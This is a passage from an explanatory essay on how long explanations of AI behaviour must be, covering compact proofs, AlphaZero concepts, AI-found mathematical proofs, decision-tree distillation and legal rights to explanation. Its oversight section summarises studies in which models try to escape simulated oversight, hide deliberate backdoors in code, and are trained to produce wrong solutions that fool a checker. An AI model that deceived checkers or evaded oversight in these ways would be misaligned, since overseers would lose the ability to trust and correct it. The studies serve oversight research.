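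For safety, the claim would have to cover rare failures as well as average performance. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines small transformers that can be converted into readable Python code. Some of the resulting programs made no mistakes on a sample of test inputs, but a formal verifier found other inputs on which they failed. Gross thinks compact proofs could cover such cases without a new strategy, though with possibly much weaker guarantees, because they already divide the inputs into groups and find the worst result in each. A proof might show, for example, that for any input up to a certain length, a second model would never classify the first model's output as instructions for making a bomb.

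Gross does not expect useful proofs about deployed language models as they stand today. At best, a proof might involve running the model on nearly every input and skipping a few that are almost identical to others, such as texts that differ only in a capital letter. Gross sees more hope for high-stakes uses in which developers are willing to retrain a model until it fits the explanation. A proof about the retrained model would not apply to the original, and developers would have to measure how much capability the model lost in retraining.

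## Does the explanation needed grow with the gap in capability?

The networks in those proofs did tasks that the researchers could do themselves, finding the largest of four numbers and adding on a clock. A system is harder to judge when it has knowledge that its judges lack. The capability gap is the difference in skill or knowledge between a system and the person or model judging it. If explanations must lengthen quickly as this gap widens, people might be able to justify the behaviour of 2026 systems but not that of their successors.

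In some cases the explanation should not get longer as the capability gap grows, because the answer comes with a short certificate, meaning evidence that is easy to check however hard it was to find. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97, whether a child or a supercomputer found the factors.

In other cases the length of an explanation might grow in proportion to the number of concepts the reader lacks. A chess master can explain a plan to another master in one sentence. A beginner needs the same sentence plus one explanation for each unfamiliar term.

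In the worst case, the explanation's length grows exponentially with the depth of the reasoning. If each step depends on three others, and each of those on three more, every extra level roughly triples that length.

### A tree or a glossary

A made-up example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that explaining one unfamiliar concept takes 200 words and relies on three other unfamiliar concepts, each of which relies on three more. With L levels below the concept at the top, the explanation takes

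200 × (1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3^L) words

Four levels need 121 explanations, or about 24,000 words. Six levels need 1,093 explanations, or about 219,000 words, which would take more than 15 hours to read at 238 words a minute. Twenty levels would need over a trillion words.

These totals count a concept again every time another concept relies on it. If only 60 of the concepts are distinct, a shared glossary that explains each once takes 12,000 words, however deeply those concepts combine. Lomont's search routine for noughts and crosses shrank for the same reason once it could skip boards it had already visited.

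A glossary saves words, but the reader has to remember more. To understand the last entry, they need to recall all the earlier ones it depends on. In the experiments with recommendations for aliens, a handful of new definitions slowed people down, so 12,000 words of linked definitions would take far longer to learn than the 50 minutes it takes to read them.

The saving also depends on how often the concepts recur. If a system's advantage over people consists of a million unrelated facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, the glossary has a million entries. A more capable system may have more concepts that people lack, and 600 of them would take 120,000 words. With a glossary, the explanation therefore grows in proportion to the number of missing concepts instead of exponentially, so people can cope with it for much longer, though not indefinitely.

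### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero to study how many concepts people lack and how much teaching each one takes. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, which ends with a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal values. They looked for a v that satisfies

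v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's internal state in the preferred line and z⁻ its state in a rejected one. In other words, the concept is at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose. Some plans work by avoiding something, and for those the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that fit, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which keeps the concept simple.

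This produced many candidates, and the researchers kept only those they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. That version agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the moves in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed 27.1% of the rest, which AlphaZero's own games represented no better than human games did. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

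Many of the rejected candidates were probably not too hard for people to learn, since Schut and colleagues expected some to be familiar already and others to apply to only one position. But because of the selection, the concepts they went on to teach were unusually teachable, at least to a program.

The pupil learned the remaining concepts far faster than AlphaZero had discovered them. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds of playing itself.

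Four grandmasters then took the same kind of course. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's chosen move and main lines of play for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
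|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles at each stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the second set may simply have been easier. The players may also have learned only that the right answer tends to be a surprising move. Schut and colleagues also point out that the scores may understate what the players learned, because grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

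One concept involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes a pawn move from the opponent, and then retreats it to the natural square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster understood this after seeing the line, and went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four. On another concept, valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in another afterwards.

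The ideas in these plans were mostly familiar. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from people in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, since it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early. If so, defining the concepts would leave much of the difference unexplained, because the grandmasters already know them. They lack a sense of when each concept matters, which may take many examples to convey.

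A crude measure suggests that the number of chess concepts humans are missing is not enormous. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games into the network, then counted how many independent directions its internal values spanned for each set. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. If each of the 412 extra directions were a concept that took 200 words to explain, a glossary would take about 82,000 words, the length of a novel. However, a direction may not correspond to a concept, and two sets of games can span the same directions but combine them very differently.

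### Whether a stronger Go program must be harder to explain

Lillicrap and Kording's view that every further rule still improves play in Go implies a trade-off, in which stronger programs need longer explanations.

A simpler game shows that the explanation needed does not always grow with the gap in capability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for a game in which two players take turns counting upwards, each saying between one and four numbers, and the first to say "21" wins. The best strategy is to finish each turn on 1, 6, 11 or 16, because the player can then always bring the opponent's turn and their own next turn to a total of five numbers, and so reach 21 first. A program that plays this way always wins when it goes first, and one sentence explains it completely. A mediocre program that follows a dozen partly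 correct rules would take longer to describe.

So a stronger program may have replaced many exceptions with one principle, or it may have added thousands of exceptions. Which happens depends on the game and on how close the program is to perfect play. In Go, people have long failed to write down a compact strategy, which supports Lillicrap and Kording's view, at least for the range of strength that has been studied. The AlphaZero results show that some of a superhuman program's ideas can be taught with only a few examples, but those ideas are a small and carefully selected part of what it learned. The chess table that defeated two masters in Toronto suggests that the best play may look to everyone like a list of unrelated moves.

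Researchers could test this with a series of Go programs of increasing strength, measuring how long an explanation has to be for the same reader to predict the same share of each program's moves. If the length levelled off or fell as the programs improved, the supposed trade-off would be much less worrying.

### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Besides the counting game, Engels and colleagues studied how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They measured the gap in capability using Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9% of the points available in their games. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They then gave each model two more ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the system trying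 to escape oversight.

The researchers used these ratings to calculate the chance that nested oversight succeeds. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller but creates more opportunities for failure, so the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

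| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find its one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further for stronger systems. But this study measures how often oversight succeeds, not how long the explanations are. The researchers did not test whether a longer debate would have helped the judge, or whether too little explanation caused the overseer to fail in the other games. In Backdoor Code, the overseer had no explanation because the researchers removed all the comments from the program before the overseer read it.

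Debate is the only one of these games in which the stronger models are meant to inform the overseer, and it has by far the highest rate. More capable judges were more accurate, but models with higher general ratings were no better at misleading the judge, presumably because an equally able opponent was arguing the other side. However, the comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who picks one of two sides at random is right half the time, whereas a random guess among the six players in Mafia would be right much less often. The main results also come from a single set of questions, and on one of the three other sets the judge's general ability made little difference.

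Developers can also train a model to explain itself to a weaker checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, with school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its written solutions became harder to follow, and people working under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them. They then added a much smaller model as a checker, and rewarded the larger model sometimes for correct solutions that the checker accepted and sometimes for wrong solutions that fooled it. The checker learned from both kinds of solution over several rounds.

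Correct solutions written for the small checker also became easier for people to judge, which suggests that models and people find some of the same things hard to follow. The deliberately wrong solutions became harder for people to catch. The model with the clearest solutions gained only about half as much accuracy from training as the one trained for correctness alone.

This result adds another possibility to the three patterns of growth. A model can give up some of its ability so that a weaker reader can follow its work, instead of writing a longer explanation. That trade-off may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious. It is unclear how it changes as the gap widens, because people could solve these problems themselves. The researchers also used known correct answers to train the checker, which would not be possible for problems that nobody can solve.

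### Proofs that people could check before they understood them

In 2026 AI systems solved many mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve. This amounts to a natural experiment, because people could compare the AI's proofs with the versions mathematicians wrote afterwards. These proofs justify mathematical claims, not claims about how an AI system behaves, but they show what it takes to explain an answer to readers who could not find it themselves.

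The shortest certificate was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a tiny social media post after using the model Fable 5.

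The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map in three variables whose formulas fit on three lines. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A patient student could confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and other machine-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement. The gap in capability between Fable and its readers did not make the check longer.

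The formulas do not explain why such a map exists, a question the mathematician Terence Tao took up in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have more than 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a solution seems very unlikely.

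Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product and the multiplication cannot be undone overall. But if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, a small change cannot make their roots swap places, so anyone who knows roughly which pair went in can recover it from the product. The last step restricts the pairs to a set that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proved this equivalence by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

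Tao's What's new post is 2,438 words long, while the map takes three lines. The post's length also depended on the intended reader, because Tao replaced the usual tools of algebraic geometry with longhand estimates from analysis. People also stop asking for explanation at different points. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen used a few simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formulas, but described the coefficients as an open problem.

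Other results had long proofs that people then shortened. Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler and more general version of the proof in about four pages. The model's argument had to control many prime numbers at once, which required carefully balancing several quantities. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, saw that a single prime was enough. The paper uses 101, and describes the model's approach as "unnecessarily subtle".

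Four pages are enough only for readers who already know much number theory. A computer that checks proofs needs every step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a translation of the disproof into the proof language Lean that takes 14,831 lines, even though it assumes two earlier theorems without proof. Another group's translation takes roughly 33,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, these would fill about 300 and 660 pages. The gap in knowledge between an expert and a proof checker therefore made the explanation at least 70 times longer, and two translations for the same checker differed in length by a factor of more than two.

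The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how quickly people can simplify a result once they know it is true. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. It held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a faster method, whose number of steps is roughly

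2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

along with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) could already recommend a simpler account by Ryan O'Donnell to anyone who wanted to understand the proof. Shiva Kintali had posted another on the day of the announcement, as Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, recorded.

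These versions are simpler partly because they prove less, just as narrower claims about networks can be justified with shorter explanations. Kintali shows only that for any ε above zero, some method takes about 2^(εn) steps. This is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the bound is weaker than OpenAI's.

A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof that does not rely on other papers. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) gives its length as 18 pages. The only available figure for OpenAI's paper is 67 pages, from the blog post *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026). If that figure is right, the later proof is a little over a quarter as long. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves but used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions. People may therefore shorten explanations from AI systems much faster with AI help than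 they could alone.

Some proofs were harder to understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs released that day. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to work out what one component was supposed to do by combining statements scattered through the paper.

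Much of that difficulty came from poor writing rather than the depth of the ideas. A later talk abstract, in the *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* of Aaronson's blog, offers specialists a "mental map" of what seems to be the same proof. It describes one main innovation (a new kind of code) and a couple of smaller ingredients. Readers who know the field may therefore have been missing only a few concepts, even though the original paper made it seem like many.

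Aaronson also described accepting a proof without understanding it. A company called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, open since 2009, about polynomials and the limits of quantum computers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson says he believes the proof because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts had read and understood it. Four computer scientists had already written an exposition. Such evidence can justify a person in believing a result even if they know almost nothing about why it is true.

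A Lean certificate shows that a formal statement follows from the rules, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Johan Commelin, who directs a library of formalised mathematics, says that this check requires human experts and cannot be done automatically. He added that some of OpenAI's formal statements appeared to be weaker than the results in the papers. By 9 October, OpenAI was claiming Lean proofs for about 42% of the 722 papers it had released, and it had withdrawn three others because of a misplaced minus sign.

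A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so people have little to read if a machine checks the proof. A claim such as "this system will not deceive its users" has no agreed formal statement. A machine could check a very long argument for some precise version of that claim, but people would still have to decide whether the version covered every kind of deception they care about, including kinds that only the more capable system could think of.

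## Can rules or a few decisive features stand in for the full explanation?

People responsible for a program that flies a drone or scores loan applications often settle for something simpler than a proof. They build a set of rules that imitates the program's behaviour and read those instead, or they ask for the few facts that determined a single decision. Both kinds of explanation can be short and still have an exact meaning, so readers can work out what is missing.

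### Copying a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The resulting policy links every situation, or state, to an action. To explain a policy, researchers often train a decision tree to imitate it. These trees resemble Shapiro's chess rules, except that no expert first divides the problem into named parts.

An early attempt dealt with handwritten digits. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, built trees that branch by probability. At each node, the program multiplies every pixel x by a learned weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and goes right with probability

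p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a fixed guess about the digit. Trained on the correct labels alone, a tree with eight levels was right on 94.45% of test images. Trained on a blend of the labels and a network's predictions, it reached 96.76%, while the network scored 99.21%. The explanation of one answer is the list of eight sets of weights along the most likely path, more than 6,000 numbers in all. Some of them make sense when viewed as pictures. One node separates a 3 from an 8 by checking for ink in the two places that would close up the 3. On another task, recognising letters from numerical measurements, the tree made more than four times as many errors as the networks it copied.

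In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used ordinary decision trees, in which each question compares one measurement with a threshold. Their method, VIPER, first records the network's action in every state as it plays, then uses a standard program to fit a tree to these records. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it to states that the network would never reach. VIPER adds the network's actions for those states to the records and fits a new tree. For the video game Pong, it repeated this 80 times and kept the best tree.

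VIPER also gives each state s a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's expected reward from that state, and Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it takes action a first. The minimum is over all possible actions, so the weight is the expected reward lost by taking the worst one. In Pong, the weight is small when the ball is far away, because almost any move will do, and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle, because one wrong move loses the point. The weights make the tree use more of its questions on states where the choice of action matters most.

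With the weights, a perfect score of 21 in Pong took a tree with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 without them. A tree with 127 nodes scored 20, so most of the 769-node tree's questions served only to gain the last point. The trees also had an easier task than the network they copied, because they received the position and speed of the ball and paddle as numbers, while the network had to find them in the image.

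In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves (2,047 nodes in total).

| Task | Source | Limit or size of tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 |
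| Balancing a pole on a cart | Ringer and Tokic | 1,024 leaves | 500 | 488 |
| Half-cheetah | Ringer and Tokic | 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker (a simulated walking robot) | Ringer and Tokic | 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| Landing a spacecraft | Ringer and Tokic | 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 |

The smaller half-cheetah tree scored 44% lower than the network it copied, while the larger one scored only 4% lower. The smaller tree still had the higher score because it copied a much better network, though the two studies may have used slightly different versions of the task. Because the percentage lost depends on how good the original network was, a tree that loses more can still perform better.

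Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing the least-used branches, and measured the reward after each round because some rarely used branches are crucial. In a version of the landing task, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average score from about 237 to 206. The average was even lower at some sizes in between, but scores varied so much from one landing to the next that these differences may mean little.

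The number of inputs seems to matter most. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. Some reached the passing score in Pong, which has 20 inputs, and in half-cheetah, which has 17, but none did in Seaquest, which has 180.

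Kohler and colleagues also measured separately how much work it takes to trace one decision and to read the whole policy. Trees did well when tracing one decision, but could do worse than a small network when reading the whole policy. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, a person can trace any decision through ten questions in a minute, but must read all 1,023 questions to know what the tree does in every state.

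If a good short tree exists, understanding the network's internals may help find it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that extracts a tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods that use only a network's answers. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal values encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly.

### What the copy proves about the network

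The evidence a decision tree needs depends on whether it replaces a network or explains it. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the new tree never loses.

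The original network did not make this mistake, but the researchers could not tell whether it made others. Their proof is a good reason to use the tree instead of the network, but not a reason to trust the network.

To draw conclusions about the network from a decision tree that imitates it, one has to know how often the two disagree and what harm a disagreement could do. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) attempts this for five simulated drones that search a grid for targets. Each drone's tree had about 1,801 leaves and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of states. With about 4,201 leaves, agreement rose only to 98.3%. From the smaller trees, Farooq and Iqbal calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision during a 200-step flight, below their limit of 1%.

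In the worst case, every disagreement causes a collision. The network's collision rate p is then at most

p ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing. The bound would fall below 1% only if the tree disagreed with the network in no more than about one state in 29,000, and the disagreement rate stayed far above that even when the number of leaves was more than doubled.

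Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the networks themselves through 10,000 simulated flights and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The tree's estimates for three safety properties were all within 0.6 percentage points of the simulated results. That is reassuring, but here the simulation justifies the claim about the networks and would have done so without any trees. The trees are still useful to auditors, who can trace the paths that lead to collisions and read parts of 8 to 15 nodes instead of the whole tree. However, those parts depend on 50 features that the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, agreement fell to 78.2%.

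An exact mathematical model of the task makes it possible to guarantee performance. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that takes the best possible policy for such a model and looks for a smaller decision tree that performs worse by at most a chosen amount, ε. In one example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without sliding into obstacles. An exact tree for the best policy had 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the choice makes no difference, such as those the robot never reaches, reduced it to 21 nodes with no loss of performance. Accepting a 0.1-percentage-point lower chance of success reduced it to five, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right, then down". With ε at 0.01, nearly half of 38 test problems needed only a single node, which recommends the same action everywhere.

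These policies were calculated, not produced by neural networks. The guarantee covers only the result from the starting position, so the small tree may choose differently from the original policy in many states. The tree shows how to do the task well, but someone could not rely on it to predict what the original policy would do in an emergency.

Readers also need to check which tree a fidelity score applies to. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a 100-leaf tree that matches a network's preferred action in 78.3% of states, but the diagram shows only the top three of the tree's 18 levels, so the score doesn't apply to the part the reader sees. A larger copy of the network doesn't always match it better. In the same study, a collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched the network in only 63.3% of states.

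### The features that settle one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan does not need a tree that covers every applicant. For a single decision, the formal counterpart of a short explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible z

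Suppose a bank's model gives 3 points for an income large enough for the loan, 3 for no missed payments, 2 for savings, and 2 for more than a year in the same job. It approves anyone with at least 5 points. One applicant earns too little, has missed two payments, has no savings and has just changed jobs. She gets 0 points, so the model refuses her.

All four facts together are a sufficient reason, but some of them may be unnecessary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the usual way to find the unnecessary ones. A program starts with the full set and removes each fact in turn, putting it back if the decision could then change.

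| Feature the program tries to drop | Most points she could have if that feature and those already dropped were free to vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Job | 2 | Still refused, so drop it |
| Savings | 4 | Still refused, so drop it |
| Missed payments | 7 | Might be approved, so keep it |
| Income | 7 | Might be approved, so keep it |

Her income and missed payments are therefore a minimal sufficient reason, meaning that neither can be dropped. But the result depends on the order in which the program tries to drop features. If it drops income first, it ends up with missed payments, savings and job, which is also a minimal reason but has three features instead of two.

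A contrastive reason is a set of features that would change the decision if they were different. The applicant would have been approved with a higher income and some savings, so income and savings together form a contrastive reason. *Hard to Explain* (2024) relates contrastive reasons to sufficient ones: a set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the remaining features could flip the decision. Income and missed payments are sufficient because savings and job together are worth only 4 points.

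One can also ask for a set of features that is sufficient for every applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a model has only one minimal set of this kind, unless it always gives the same answer. For the bank's model, that set contains all four features, because each one changes the decision for at least one applicant. The applicant's reason contains only two because it only has to cover people like her.

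### How short a reason can be

A model with many inputs can have a short sufficient reason for one decision and a very long one for another. If a single fact rules an applicant out, that fact alone is a sufficient reason, however many features the model uses. But if a model takes a majority vote of 101 yes-or-no features and all 101 are "yes", a reason that guarantees the outcome has to fix 51 of them.

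Allowing a small chance of error can make the reason much shorter. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes measuring a reason's reliability as the fraction of all possible settings of the free features that leave the decision unchanged. Fixing only the loan applicant's low income leaves eight possible settings of the other three features, and the model refuses in five of them, or 62.5%. In the majority vote, fixing 16 features is enough to preserve the outcome in 95% of cases. With about ten times as many features (1,001), certainty requires fixing about ten times as many (501), but 95% requires only about three times as many (about 51).

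These percentages give every setting equal weight. Real applicants' features are related. If people with low incomes rarely have savings, low income alone would predict refusal more than 62.5% of the time. A reason that holds for 95% of random settings might hold for a larger or much smaller share of real applicants.

For images, researchers often require only that the decision stay the same when the free pixels change by no more than some limit. The size of the reason depends heavily on this limit. If the limit is so small that no permitted change to the image affects the answer, the empty set is a sufficient reason. This is useful to know about the network's stability, but it doesn't explain why the network gave that answer. Raising the limit makes the reason longer, so a report that 20 pixels are sufficient means little unless it also states the limit.

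Finding the shortest reason can be very hard, but Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) showed in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that it is quick for a linear scoring model like the bank's. A program ranks the features by how much each could help the applicant, then fixes them one by one, starting with the most helpful, until the outcome is certain.

The task is harder for other models, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) summarises. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is NP-hard, so a method that was always fast would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The questions along a tree's path always form a sufficient reason, but some of them may be unnecessary, and a different set of features might be smaller.

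For neural networks the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever happens next?" Here the choice is a set of features that has to work for every setting of the others. Even checking a proposed set is hard in general, because 30 yes-or-no features outside the set have more than a billion possible settings. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) instead trains networks to produce a short reason along with each answer. This avoids the search, but someone still has to check that the reason is sufficient.

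Accepting some error shortens the shortest reason but, in the worst case, makes it even harder to find. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding it is NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as a list of logical conditions. A program has to choose a set of features and also count how many settings of the other features preserve the decision, and exact counting is generally harder than finding one exception. None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation does not affect them.

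The hardness is less of an obstacle because a bank does not need the shortest possible reason. It can drop features one at a time, which takes only one check per feature, and each check can be approximate. If 1,000 random settings of the free features all leave the decision unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of settings would change it, though the test could still miss a rare exception.

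### What the law asks for

European courts have had to decide how long an explanation should be. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

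The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". The court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. By this standard, a bank could not satisfy an applicant by giving her all of a network's weights or a complete record of its calculations.

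The court based this on the purpose of the explanation, which is to help people understand the reasons for such decisions well enough to exercise their right to contest them effectively. It suggested that, for a credit profile, telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is close to a contrastive reason. A minimal sufficient reason might not be enough by itself, because the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the reason in the loan example leaves out two of the four features.

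The case also shows that a short explanation can be wrong. The credit agency told the woman that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the explanation, she needed the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all of that. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see and could at least compare the longer account with the short one.

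Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains another right to explanation, which covers the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Credit scoring is a high-risk use. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), EU lawmakers adopted changes in June 2026 under which the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. It is doubtful whether an applicant could rely on Article 86 before then, though the GDPR right already applies.

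### Whether a reason justifies the decision

A sufficient reason justifies one claim about a model, that it makes the same decision for everyone with the stated features. If low income and missed payments are sufficient for refusal, the bank refuses everyone with both, whatever their savings or job. A refused applicant can use this to look for inconsistent treatment, because a single approved applicant with both features would prove that they aren't sufficient.

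The explanation is less helpful if she wants to overturn the decision. Suppose the missed payments were a clerical error and the bank corrects its records. She now has 3 points, but the model still refuses her because her income, savings and job are also a sufficient reason. The explanation she received was accurate and as short as possible, yet removing half of the reason it gave did not change the decision. A contrastive reason would have shown her that she also needed savings or a longer time in her job.

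For the bank's regulator, a complete list of reasons would be more useful. In this model, three reasons cover every possible refusal and so describe the whole model: low income and missed payments; low income, no savings and a new job; and missed payments, no savings and a new job. But a complete list can also be far too long to use. A model that takes a majority vote of 101 yes-or-no features is fully described by that rule, yet it has about 2 × 10^29 minimal reasons for answering "yes", one for each set of 51 features. Reasons that list particular features cannot express a rule about how many features are "yes", so they can make a simple system look very complicated.

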